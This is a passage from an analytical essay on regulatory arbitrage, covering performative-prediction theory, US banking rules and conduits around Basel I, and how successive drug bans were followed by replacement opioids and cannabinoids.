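Here ε is the sensitivity of behaviour, meaning how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule. The curvature γ measures how sharply losses rise as the rule moves away from its best setting. The smoothness constant β limits how fast the slope of the losses can change as the rule or the data change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If β is twice γ and ε is 0.25, the distance at least halves each time. If ε is 0.75, the multiplier could be as high as 1.5, and the rule may swing back and forth forever. For every value of ε at or above γ/β, refitting fails in some cases.

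They also proved that, under a further condition on the losses, stable and optimal rules are close together when behaviour isn't very sensitive or the losses curve sharply. This result doesn't cover the bank's cut-off, because the bank counts each loan as either right or wrong, so its losses jump instead of curving.

They then simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people, each of whom could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. The rule settled within a few rounds of refitting when people responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. Adjusting it in small steps made it settle even in some cases where the theorems gave no guarantee, so the formal condition may be stricter than necessary. As in the spam test, the original data were real, but a formula generated people's responses.

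Later work extends these results to more complicated settings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar convergence results for several decision-makers who update at the same time and for people who influence one another. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates such results to language models retrained on generated text. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that simple refitting can settle far from the optimum or fail to settle, and one of its remedies is to discourage large changes from one rule to the next. The officials who moved their wheat forecast halfway did much the same. An agency that overreacts to each new set of figures can do worse than one that takes smaller steps, so the slowness that Kane saw as a handicap may sometimes help.

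Regulators also have to judge how people will respond before everyone has done so. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study predictions that affect a sample, the whole population or both. In their worst case, people in the sample make the prediction come true, but the wider population makes it false. An agency could face this problem if it tested a rule on a few firms that behaved well because they were in the trial. They also find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops ways to measure how uncertain estimates are when policies change the underlying data.

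### What the models hold fixed

The convergence results in Perdomo and colleagues' framework depend on the assumption that the same rule produces the same data whenever the regulator uses it. People in the model can respond to a new rule, but they can't discover a new way of responding to an old one. Many models of strategic classification make this restriction explicit. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), for example, represents the possible manipulations as a graph, with a link between two positions if an agent can move from one to the other. The graph is given in advance, like the table in Ashby's game.

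Suppose the bank has settled on a cut-off of 70, and a company then begins selling a way to add 30 points to a score for £1,000. Everyone with a true score of 40 or more can now get a loan, and the bank makes 2,000 bad loans under a rule that had been perfect. If the bank finds out about the service, it can raise the cut-off to 90 and sort applicants correctly again. But it can't account for the service before anyone has thought of it, and it couldn't have predicted the service from the old data or the proof of convergence.

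Models in which both sides evolve don't necessarily escape this restriction. In *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), citizens either pay tax or evade it, and officials are either fair or corrupt. Both groups tend to copy neighbours who do better. Higher fines make it easier for compliance to take hold. With a fine of 1.1 times the tax, paying appears only when public spending multiplies what people contribute by about 2.4, but with a fine of 1.6 times the tax, a multiplier of 1.75 is enough. Citizens in the model have no third option, so a larger penalty for evasion can't make a legal workaround the cheapest choice, as it did in the previous section's example.

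Even with many strategies available, rivals may repeat old ones instead of making lasting progress. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain how this happens between two competing populations, such as robot predators and prey. Each population keeps beating its current opponents by rediscovering tricks it had abandoned when the opponents were different. Simione and Nolfi got lasting progress by keeping only changes that also worked against opponents outside the training group. A regulator could similarly check each new rule against old workarounds as well as current ones.

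*Modelling SARS-CoV-2 coevolution with genetic algorithms* (Vié, 2021) suggests using simulated evolution to find loopholes in financial regulations before investors do. Its own model is of the coronavirus, and in it more infectious variants evolved considerably faster against policies that adapted than against a fixed policy. The model represents each virus as a string of genes that can only be on or off, and each policy as a combination of up to 46 measures. It can try a huge number of combinations, but it can't invent a new measure.

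### Counting replacements

A different kind of model is needed to show what happens when the set grows. The following one is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let x be the number of open workarounds. People discover a new ones a month independently of anything the regulator does. The regulator closes them at a rate c, so it closes cx a month. Each closure leads to b new workarounds on average, where b is the replacement rate. Then

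dx/dt = a − (1 − b)cx

With a = 10, c = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the backlog settles at 10/(0.4 × 0.5) = 50 workarounds. At that point the regulator closes 25 a month and 25 new ones appear, of which 10 are independent discoveries and 15 are replacements. If the regulator works ten times faster, the backlog falls to 5.

| Replacement rate (b) | Closing rate 0.5 | Closing rate 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | settles at 20 | settles at 2 |
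| 0.6 | settles at 50 | settles at 5 |
| 0.9 | settles at 200 | settles at 20 |
| 1 | grows by 10 a month | grows by 10 a month |
| 1.2 | eventually doubles about every 7 months | eventually doubles about every 3 weeks |

When the replacement rate is below 1, a faster regulator always has a smaller backlog in the long run. At 1, speed makes no difference. Above 1, each closure adds more workarounds than it removes, so working faster makes the backlog grow faster. A slow regulator can compensate by reducing the replacement rate. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.6 shrinks the backlog as much as closing workarounds four times as fast.

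The equation assumes that an agency with a backlog a hundred times larger can close a hundred times as many workarounds a month, which overstates what a regulator can do. If the agency has only enough staff to close 20 a month and b is 0.6, those closures lead to 12 replacements, so the backlog falls by 8. But 10 independent discoveries also arrive each month, so the backlog grows by 2 a month indefinitely, even though the replacement rate is well below 1.

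The equation also counts workarounds without measuring their harm, so one that a thousand firms use counts the same as one that nobody uses. If b is 1.2 but each replacement does half as much harm as the workaround it replaced, closing a workaround still removes more harm than it adds. At a closing rate of 0.5, the number of workarounds would grow without limit, but total harm would level off at the amount done by 50 workarounds of the original kind.

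There is also no reason to expect the replacement rate, b, to stay constant. At a closing rate of 0.5 per month, a workaround lasts two months on average, but at 5 it lasts about six days. Few designs would pay for themselves in six days, so a faster regulator should face a lower replacement rate, and the last row of the table probably exaggerates the danger of closing workarounds quickly. The rate would rise if workarounds became easier to find, for instance if firms could use AI tax planners. It also depends on how the regulator closes a workaround. Banning 6-methyl nicotine by name would leave more replacements to find than a law covering anything with nicotine's effects.

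## How did banks respond to successive rules?

Finance should have a high replacement rate, and we can check this against more than ninety years of American banking rules and banks' responses to them. Inflation, cheaper computing and investors' demand lead to new financial products, as rules do, so some of what looks like a response to a rule might have appeared anyway.

### Ceilings on deposit interest

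In 1933 Congress banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and told the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to limit the interest on savings deposits. According to an influential theory, banks had helped cause the Depression by competing too hard for deposits. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) explains that the Fed's limits, known as Regulation Q, had little effect until the late 1960s because market rates were generally lower. In 1955, banks could pay up to 2½% on savings while Treasury bills (short-term US government debt) paid 1¾%, so hardly anyone needed a way around the limit.

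By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5%. The Fed kept raising the ceilings. After one increase, large banks drew so much money away from savings and loan associations, which financed housing, that mortgages became very hard to get. Congress responded by extending the ceilings to those associations.

Market rates kept rising in the 1970s, and banks found other ways to reward depositors. They gave away toasters and umbrellas, and they processed cheques below cost. Savings banks introduced NOW accounts, which paid interest but let customers make payments much as they would by cheque.

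Savers could also take their money out of the banks. A money market fund pools its investors' money, buys short-term debt such as Treasury bills and passes on the interest. It isn't a bank, so Regulation Q did not apply to it. Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) describes the funds as beginning "largely as a workaround". The first opened in 1972, and there were 36 by 1975. According to The Global Treasurer's *US Money Market Funds* (2006), their assets stayed between $3 billion and $4 billion until late 1977, grew by more than $2 billion a month in early 1979, and passed $200 billion by 1981–82.

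In 1979, while this was happening, Cook and Duffield asked in *Money Market Mutual Funds* whether the funds were a reaction to regulation or a lasting innovation, and concluded that they were both. Regulation Q clearly mattered to small savers, because a Treasury bill cost at least $10,000 and anyone with less had no short-term alternative to the funds except a savings account. The funds also grew fastest when market rates were far above the ceilings.

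But institutions held 54% of the funds' shares at the end of 1978, and most of them could have bought short-term debt directly. The average individual account in a survey of 30 funds was $11,905, enough for a Treasury bill. Most investors had also kept their money in the funds in 1976 and early 1977, when the funds paid well below the ceiling on savings accounts. The funds spread risk, kept administrative costs down and let people withdraw at any time, and investors seem to have valued these services for their own sake.

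The institutional share overstates how much of the growth was unrelated to regulation, though, because some institutions were avoiding a rule other than Regulation Q. Cook and Duffield thought that at least half of the share belonged to bank trust departments, which manage money for estates and pension plans. These departments could have run similar pools themselves, but a New York law imposed heavy reporting requirements on some of them, and New York banks held 29% of all trust assets.

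Cheaper computers may explain why the funds appeared when they did. Customers move money in and out of them far more often than investors in shares or bonds do, and Cook and Duffield suggested that keeping records of these transactions was too expensive before computer prices fell in the late 1960s and 1970s.

Congress loosened the controls on banks rather than extending them to the funds. In 1980 it passed a law to phase out the ceilings on savings deposits by 1986, and in 1982 it let banks immediately offer accounts that paid market rates. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Fed, proposed that the funds at least hold reserves as banks did, but Congress refused. The ban on interest on demand deposits, which by then affected only businesses, lasted until 2011.

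The number of money market funds grew from 90 in 1980 to 649 in 1990, even though removing the ceilings let banks compete with them. This fits Cook and Duffield's argument and suggests that the funds were more than a way around Regulation Q. The ceilings probably explain why small savers moved so much money so quickly, but not why the funds lasted. Inflation also mattered, because without the high interest rates of the 1970s the ceilings would have remained as harmless as they were in 1955.

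The market in Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits held outside the United States, also helped to end the ceilings, but it began for a different reason. The Boston Fed (2001) traces it to Soviet banks in the mid-1950s that feared the US government would seize their dollars. The market's freedom from national banking rules became important later.

### Capital rules and off-balance-sheet lending

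In 1988, two years after the last ceilings on savings deposits ended, regulators from the main banking countries agreed on the Basel Accord, now known as Basel I. The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* calls it the first genuinely international banking accord and says it was meant to prevent a "race to the bottom" in capital standards. A bank had to have capital, mainly shareholders' money, equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. An ordinary company loan was weighted at 100%, so $100 million of such loans required $8 million of capital. The safest assets were weighted at zero and required no capital.

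A bank could reduce this requirement by securitising loans, which means selling them to a separate company that pays for them by issuing securities. If the investors who buy those securities bear the losses, the bank no longer needs capital against the loans. In the years before the 2008 crisis, however, banks found ways to securitise loans and still bear the losses themselves.

Banks worked around Basel I with conduits, companies they set up to buy loans and securities lasting three to five years. A conduit paid for these by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt it usually had to repay within 30 days, and then sold new paper to repay the old. The main buyers were money market funds, which had themselves grown as a way around Regulation Q.

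The bank guaranteed that buyers of the paper would get their money back. US regulators required full capital for a credit guarantee, under which the bank had to pay no matter what happened to the conduit's assets. They required none for a liquidity guarantee, which did not apply if the assets were in default and so was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of buyers. Banks made the two almost equivalent by defining default with slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, so that the paper would almost always fall due before the assets were officially in default (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez 2013, *Securitization without risk transfer*). From 2004, US regulators required a tenth of the full capital for a liquidity guarantee.

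Suppose a bank has $2 billion of loans with a risk weight of 100% and holds exactly the capital the rules require. It moves half of the loans to a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, and uses the cash to repay some of its debt and return the spare capital to shareholders. Investors then stop buying the conduit's paper, and the bank has to buy the loans back at full price, although they are now worth 5% less.

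| $ million | All loans kept by the bank | Half moved to a conduit |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's balance sheet | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Capital required for those loans (8%) | 160 | 80 |
| Capital required for the guarantee (0.8%) | 0 | 8 |
| Total capital | 160 | 88 |
| Loss on the $1,000 million of loans | 50 | 50 |
| Capital left after the loss | 110 | 38 |
| Capital required for the remaining $1,950 million | 156 | 156 |

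The bank loses the same amount either way, but with the conduit it has about a third as much capital left.

American banks also had to pass a leverage test, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. Enron had hidden debts in companies similar to conduits, and after it collapsed in 2001, US accounting authorities moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, where the leverage test would count them. Banks found an exemption that let a conduit stay off the balance sheet if the bank sold the conduit's expected loss to someone else. Because past default rates were low, the expected loss was only about 0.1% of a conduit's assets. In the example above, the bank would sell a note whose buyer would bear about $1 million of losses, and the bank would remain responsible for the rest. Citibank restructured two large conduits this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit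 assets on its balance sheet.

In July 2004 the US bank regulators made permanent the exclusion of conduit assets from risk-weighted capital requirements. The amount of asset-backed commercial paper had been flat since late 2001, when the accounting review began, but rose from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

### How much did the capital rules matter?

The timing is suggestive, but mortgage lending was also booming in those years. Acharya and colleagues found better evidence by comparing banks and types of guarantee. They studied 126 American and European commercial banks, each with more than $50 billion in assets, from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity for their size made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees. For each standard deviation increase in the equity ratio, this exposure was lower by about 40% of its average. They found no such relationship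 for credit guarantees, which protected investors in nearly the same way but didn't reduce the capital a bank had to hold. A bank that only wanted the investments would have had little reason to prefer one guarantee to the other.

Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks did not sponsor conduits. This is consistent with banks elsewhere using conduits to lower their capital requirements, though these are only two countries and they may have differed in other ways.

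When the run began in August 2007, the losses fell mainly on the conduits' sponsors, as expected if they had used conduits to save capital. No investor with a liquidity guarantee had lost money by the end of 2008, and only 2.5% of all the paper had defaulted. Actual loss rates were not public, but if the conduits' assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost about $2 billion to $5 billion. The German bank Sachsen Landesbank was the first to need a bailout. Its conduits would have required extra capital equal to about 80% of what it had.

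Estimates by Acharya and colleagues suggest that banks would have lost money on conduits under a rule like Spain's. For each $1 billion of assets, conduits earned about $1 million a year in fees, judging by the few banks that published the figures, while holding full capital would have cost about $4 million a year.

But some conduits would probably have existed anyway. In January 2007, 13% of their commercial paper had credit guarantees, and about a quarter came from sponsors other than commercial banks, which had less to gain from reducing capital. *Securitization Without Risk Transfer*, by Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits in its discussion-paper version and "an important motive" in the published article. The evidence supports the stronger wording for commercial banks' liquidity guarantees, but not for securitisation in general, which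 investors also wanted for other reasons.

### After the 2008 crisis

The crisis reached the money market funds in September 2008, when the Reserve Primary Fund lost money on debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors withdrew more than $400 billion from prime funds, which hold company debt as well as government debt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later allowed funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals during a run. This rule made the next run worse, at the start of the pandemic in 2020, because it gave investors a reason to withdraw before a fund took either step. Nobody had exploited a loophole. The SEC largely abandoned the idea in 2023.

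Much of the money has since moved into more lightly regulated funds that hold only government securities. This resembles regulatory arbitrage, but the lighter rules apply to safer assets, so a regulator could count the shift as a success.

An old restriction has also returned in a new market. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In 2025 Congress banned their issuers from paying interest to holders, but some trading platforms kept paying customers "rewards" for holding them, much as banks had once given depositors toasters in place of interest.

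After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks lost mortgage business to shadow banks, which make loans without taking deposits and so avoid many banking rules. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) used a simple model of the mortgage market to attribute about 55% of shadow banks' growth to the growing regulatory burden on traditional banks and about 35% to financial technology. In the version published in 2018, the figures were about 60% and 30%.

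Technology clearly brought in some business independently of regulation. Online lenders could charge higher interest to the borrowers most likely to value convenience, which they couldn't have done if lighter rules had been their only advantage. Regulation has the larger share in both drafts, but the exact split differs between them, which shows that it depends on modelling choices.

There may be no single correct way to divide the growth of shadow banks between regulation and technology, because the two can work together, as in Kane's example of the firm that sells two products. If a shadow bank needs both a heavily regulated rival and cheap software to succeed, removing either one might prevent most of its growth, so the two effects could add up to more than 100% of that growth.

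Capital rules are not always the strongest influence on lending. In a later model, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions such as quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds and mortgage securities, affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements.

Lending to companies has also moved from banks to private credit funds, which lend money from investors such as pension funds and insurers. The funds avoid bank capital rules, but they can also decide quickly and tailor loans to unusual borrowers, so their growth alone doesn't show how much regulation contributed.

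Banks can keep their loans and still reduce the capital they need by using a synthetic risk transfer, in which they pay outside investors to bear part of any losses. Unlike most of the conduits, these deals can really transfer risk. If investors had put up $50 million in cash against the loans in the earlier example, they would have absorbed the whole loss. But if the bank had lent them $30 million of that cash with only the investment as security, the bank could still have borne up to $30 million of the loss. A supervisor therefore has to know who financed the investors as well as what the contract covers.

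### A longer rulebook

The rules grew as regulators responded to all this. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) counted 30 pages in Basel I and 347 in Basel II, the revised accord of 2004. The documents for Basel III, agreed in 2010, came to 616 pages, including those for Basel II. In *Self-Regulation's Last Stand?*, Haldane (2013) put the number of risk weights at five under Basel I and more than 200,000 under its successors.

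National laws grew as well. The Glass-Steagall Act, the main US banking law of 1933, was 37 pages long. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was 848 pages, and by July 2012 agencies had added 8,843 pages of detailed rules and finished only a third of the work. In 1980 Britain had one financial regulator for about every 11,000 people working in finance, and by 2011 it had one for every 300.

Closing loopholes accounts for only part of this growth. Banks did exploit Basel I's broad categories, for example by choosing the riskiest loans within a category, since the rules required the same capital for all of them. But regulators also wanted capital requirements to match risk more closely, and Basel II encouraged banks to calculate risk with their own models. A large bank could end up estimating thousands of default probabilities and other figures. Haldane and Madouros argued that this gave banks almost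 limitless scope for arbitrage, because outsiders could hardly check the results. In Ashby's terms, the regulators had added responses but had also given banks many more moves to choose from.

The speech's title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros suggested that simple rules might work better in finance too, because there have been too few crises to estimate a complicated model. They tested this on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of those 37 banks did not differ significantly from those of the survivors. Their simpler leverage ratios, capital divided by total assets, were on average 1.2 percentage points lower.

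The result was reversed for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio helped to predict failure among these banks, and the leverage ratio was not statistically significant. Risk weights may work better for banks with straightforward loans. Haldane and Madouros also offered an explanation that is more awkward for their case. US banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets that the leverage ratio didn't detect. If so, the leverage ratio could have worked well for the large banks largely because many of them had not been trying to meet it. Goodhart's law suggests that it would predict less well once it became the main rule.

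They also tested a model that combined five indicators of a bank's health. Estimated from 100 of the American banks, it predicted failures among the others less accurately than any of the five indicators alone. Estimated from 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and government debt a bank held. That supports simplicity in forecasting, but a forecaster, unlike a regulator, doesn't have to worry about banks rearranging their assets to improve the forecast.

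Kwak (2012) summed up the dispute over regulation after the crisis. Supporters of a simple leverage limit said it was easier to monitor and harder to game, while supporters of detailed rules said they were necessary in a complicated world. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, found the evidence for simple rules persuasive in most settings. The main objection to relying on leverage alone is that $100 million of government bonds then requires as much capital as $100 million of risky loans, so a bank at its limit has a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans. Risk weights, however, can hide risk when they are wrong. Before the euro-area debt crisis, banks could hold government bonds with a weight of zero, so their risk-weighted ratios did not reflect the risk of those bonds.

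Basel III uses both a risk-weighted capital ratio and a leverage ratio, so a bank that games one may run into the other. Haldane said in American Banker's *U.K.'s Haldane* that it was in some respects a real improvement on Basel II. But American banks had faced both tests before 2007 and got their conduits past them, using a liquidity guarantee for the risk weights and a tiny note for the leverage test. Neither ratio included loans that the rules treated as belonging to someone else. The simple Spanish and Portuguese requirement worked better because it applied to the bank's risk wherever the loans were.

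## Did banning drugs one by one, and then by class, produce new drugs?

New drugs are easier to count than banks' workarounds, because each drug is a distinct molecule that a laboratory can identify, while the legal structures banks use have no clear boundaries between them. European authorities have kept records of new drugs since 1997, so we can check whether a drug appeared before or after a ban.

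Officials use the term "new psychoactive substances" for mind-altering drugs that the United Nations drug conventions did not cover when the drugs appeared. Many imitate the effects of a banned drug, and sellers offer them as legal replacements. National authorities report new finds to the EU Early Warning System, which belongs to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), formerly the EMCDDA.

The records show when a drug was detected, which may be long after it was first made. The list for 2025 includes medetomidine, which vets have used as a sedative for decades. Laboratories also tend to find only the drugs they test for. Scully, Castle and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, describe a 2024 death in Australia in which their laboratory found one opioid only after adding it to a test in September 2025.

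### Named bans and class bans

The simplest kind of ban lists a molecule by name, so a seller can avoid it by changing one small part of the molecule. In 2018 China banned 5F-MDMB-PINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid (a drug that imitates the effects of cannabis). 4F-MDMB-BINACA, a close relative with a slightly shorter side chain, replaced it. *New psychoactive substances* (Evans-Brown, Gallegos and colleagues, 2022) reports that before 2021 China had listed more than 50 synthetic cannabinoids one at a time.

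A class ban prohibits molecules that share a given structure. Many synthetic cannabinoids have four parts: a core, a tail, a linker and a linked group. Suppose each part has ten working versions, which makes 10,000 possible drugs, though in reality many of the combinations would have no useful effect. A ban on one drug leaves 36 others that differ from it in a single part. A ban on every drug with either of two cores removes 2,000, and sellers then have to find a different core. Finding a new core is less certain than adjusting a familiar drug, so a class ban makes workarounds harder to find as well as removing options.

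China adopted a class ban in July 2021, aimed mainly at cannabinoids with two common cores, indole and indazole. Soon afterwards, cannabinoids called OXIZIDs, which have a different core, appeared on the market. Four of them reached Europe in the last six months of 2021. Their makers could build on a related drug, MDA 19, which European authorities had recorded in 2016.

In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily banned "fentanyl-related substances", variants of the powerful synthetic opioid fentanyl, as a class. Prosecutors could already treat an unlisted drug as an illegal "analogue" of a listed one, but they had to argue the chemistry and effects of each drug in court. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, the Justice Department finds such cases burdensome, and some drugs may not qualify as analogues because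 their effects are unpredictable. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* notes that the class is finite but includes thousands of chemicals. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, 2025).

A class ban also covers chemicals that nobody has studied, some of which might be useful medicines. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances after the 2018 order. Researchers still described difficulties working with drugs in the most restricted category, including how long approval took.

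### Fewer new drugs since 2015

The EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,050 new psychoactive substances added to the agency's list from 1997 to the end of 2025, including 50 that first appeared in Europe in 2025. About 400 of the substances already on the list turned up on the European market in 2024.

The table's annual figures up to 2020 come from Evans-Brown and colleagues. The later ones come from EMCDDA's *European Drug Report 2023* (2023), EMCDDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2024), EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2025) and the 2026 report. The weights are minimum estimates because countries report seizures differently. The recent weights also include imports.

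| Year | Substances reported for the first time | Tonnes seized or imported |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 13 | 0.002 |
| 2010 | 41 | 1.1 |
| 2013 | 81 | 1.9 |
| 2014 | 101 | – |
| 2015 | 98 | 4.6 |
| 2016 | 66 | 3.2 |
| 2018 | 55 | 4.1 |
| 2020 | 46 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 41 | 30.7 |
| 2023 | 26 | 41.4 |
| 2024 | 47 | 55 |
| 2025 | 50 | – |

Evans-Brown and colleagues think the fall since 2015 probably reflects restrictions on sales in Europe and on production in countries such as China. China's class bans can't explain most of the fall, because the number had already dropped to 51 by 2017, and China didn't ban fentanyl variants as a class until 2019 or synthetic cannabinoids until 2021.

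The end of open sales is a more plausible explanation. Between January 2010 and January 2012, the number of online shops that the agency found selling these drugs rose from 170 to 693, and sellers packaged them as "legal highs" under hundreds of brand names. European countries increasingly restricted this trade. Shops that sell openly need legal products more than dealers who are already breaking the law, so closing the shops would have reduced the reward for inventing new molecules. But China also began to ban more substances by name in 2015, so the two effects are hard to separate. The EUDA could not explain the steep drop in 2023.

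Counting new drugs may be a poor way to judge a class ban, as synthetic cannabinoids show. About ten new ones a year appeared in Europe between 2016 and 2020. In 2025 there were 11, excluding 16 "semi-synthetic" ones, which producers make by modifying compounds from the cannabis plant or copying the results. Nine of those 11 have an indazole core, one of the main targets of China's ban, so a wish to escape Chinese law doesn't explain them. The ban reduced supplies of the leading synthetic cannabinoids in Europe, but there are signs that producers have since started making them in Europe.

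### From fentanyl to nitazenes to orphines

Opioids are the clearest example of bans followed by replacements. Variants of fentanyl spread in North America from about 2015. The United States banned them as a class in February 2018, and China did so in 2019. In March 2019 a Canadian laboratory found isotonitazene in a toxicology case, the first such report of a nitazene. Nitazenes are a family of opioids with a different structure from fentanyl, so the class bans did not cover them. By July isotonitazene had reached Europe and the United States.

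In August 2020 the United States banned isotonitazene by name. Its use fell sharply, and from November dozens of poisonings involved another nitazene, metonitazene. More variants followed. By February 2026 countries had reported 34 nitazenes to the UN, according to *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene* (Rombolà, Maurizzi and colleagues, 2026).

China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. The EUDA (2026) warned that the ban might push the market towards other opioids, such as the orphines, a family related to brorphine. Nine new orphines have appeared in Europe since 2024, and countries reported 18 deaths linked to them between June 2024 and January 2026.

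In its 2026 report, the agency says drug producers "continue to pursue a reactive replacement strategy", switching ingredients and selling newer drugs to evade controls.

### Did the bans cause the replacements?

The three orphines that the EUDA lists among the new drugs of 2025 appeared before China banned nitazenes, so the ban did not bring them into existence. Countries formally reported them in February, April and June, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025) shows that two of them were already circulating in 2024. Two of the three new nitazenes on the EU list arrived after the ban, in September and October. Producers may have turned to orphines because they expected the ban, or in response to earlier controls on particular nitazenes. The ban could still make orphines more common.

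Metonitazene is a similar case. *Behavioural Effects and Naloxone Effectiveness With New Synthetic Opioids* (Nielsen, Silva and colleagues, 2025) gives 2019 as the year it was first identified, so it was available before the United States banned isotonitazene. The ban seems to have given sellers a reason to switch to a drug that already existed, or in Ashby's terms, to choose a row that was already in the table.

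The nitazenes are much older than any of these bans. A Swiss drug company first made them in the 1950s, and the review *Nitazenes* mentions ten deaths in Moscow in 1998. Another review, *Old Drugs and New Challenges*, suggests that illicit chemists searched old pharmacology research as American authorities banned more variants of fentanyl. That would have made a workaround easier to find, because someone else had already done the first round of testing. But Scully and colleagues note that many recent nitazenes do not appear in the original patents, so at least some of the later ones are probably new.

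Researchers differ in how confidently they link the fentanyl bans to the nitazenes. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* says the restrictions "have led to" the nitazenes, while Scully and colleagues say only that the class bans "have been associated with" opioids unrelated to fentanyl. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

The GAO found that after the United States banned fentanyl variants as a class, American law enforcement encountered fewer variants that no earlier ban had named. Officials said the class ban had reduced the incentive to make new ones. But the GAO did not determine what caused the decline, and without a similar market that had no ban, it's hard to know what would have happened without the ban.

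Nielsen and colleagues point out that fentanyl variants were uncommon in Australia, the United Kingdom and most of Europe, yet nitazenes arrived there too, so they can't have been filling a gap that a fentanyl ban had left in the local market. A ban in a country that makes drugs could still explain their arrival, because a producer who loses one export may sell its replacement everywhere. Scully and colleagues found that different nitazenes appeared in deaths in the Australian state of Victoria in a similar order to other countries, as one would expect if they came from the same suppliers.

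Profit could also have drawn producers to nitazenes without a new ban. A tiny quantity makes many doses, which helps anyone smuggling an illegal opioid. Demand for nitazenes in particular is a weaker explanation, because sellers put them in fake oxycodone and other counterfeit medicines, and many users don't know they are taking one.

Supply shocks matter too, but the Taliban's ban on opium poppies came too late to have started this chain. It was imposed in April 2022, three years after isotonitazene appeared, and traffickers have been drawing on large stocks of Afghan opium. A supply shock probably did help create a new product in the cannabis market. Swiss farmers grew so much low-strength hemp that its price collapsed, and sellers began spraying it with synthetic cannabinoids to pass it off as ordinary cannabis.

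The best evidence that producers respond to bans comes from new substances that closely fit a gap in the law. The OXIZIDs appeared just after China's 2021 ban, China was the main source of Europe's synthetic cannabinoids, and the new core fell just outside the legal definition. "Designer precursors", which closely resemble banned ingredients for drugs such as amphetamine, are even harder to explain except as a response to bans. They usually have no known legitimate use, drug users don't want them for their own sake, and their main advantage over the banned ingredients is that they are not yet illegal.

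### How many replacements for each ban?

Even these detailed records don't give a reliable rate at which new drugs replace banned ones. Between 1997 and 2021, the EU brought 27 new substances under control in all its member states, while 884 appeared, or about 33 for each one controlled. But individual countries banned many more under their own laws, and many of the 884 had nothing to do with the EU's 27 decisions.

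China's ban on synthetic cannabinoids allows a narrower estimate. European seizures in 2020 included at least five drugs with the chemical cores that the ban targeted, and four OXIZIDs appeared in the six months after it. If all four were replacements, the rate was at most 0.8 new drugs for each one banned, though a longer period might raise that figure. The rate also depends heavily on whether we count each banned drug or the whole ban, since counting the ban as one restriction gives a rate of four.

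The long-run figures for Europe also suggest that each ban produced fewer than one new drug on average. The number of older substances that turn up there each year has stayed at roughly 350 to 400 since 2015. If each ban had produced more than one new drug, the number in circulation should have grown faster and faster as countries banned more of them. Worldwide, however, UNODC counted 688 different substances in 2024, the most it has recorded in a year, and 101 of them were new. Better testing could account for some of that increase.

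Neither figure includes workarounds that use an old drug. After China banned the stimulant 3-MMC in 2015, European authorities seized significantly less of it. Around 2020 the drug came back, this time from India. Suppliers had found a way around the ban, but the count of new substances did not change because the drug was not new.

### More drugs or more harm?

The number of new substances is a poor guide to how much people take. The number in 2024 was about half that in 2015, but the weight authorities reported was twelve times as great. Five substances made up almost 90% of that weight, and four of them were cathinones, a family of stimulants. Most of the cathinones came from a few bulk imports from India, mainly through the Netherlands, which banned the family as a class in July 2025.

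Weight is also a poor measure of harm. European seizures of nitazene powder fell from 10 kilograms in 2023 to 7 kilograms in 2024, while the number of nitazene tablets that authorities found rose from 23,000 to more than 50,000. A replacement can be much more or much less dangerous than the drug it replaces. Among the 13 opioids that Nielsen and colleagues reviewed, one was weaker than morphine in a test on mice, while another was about ten times as potent as fentanyl in a test on rats.

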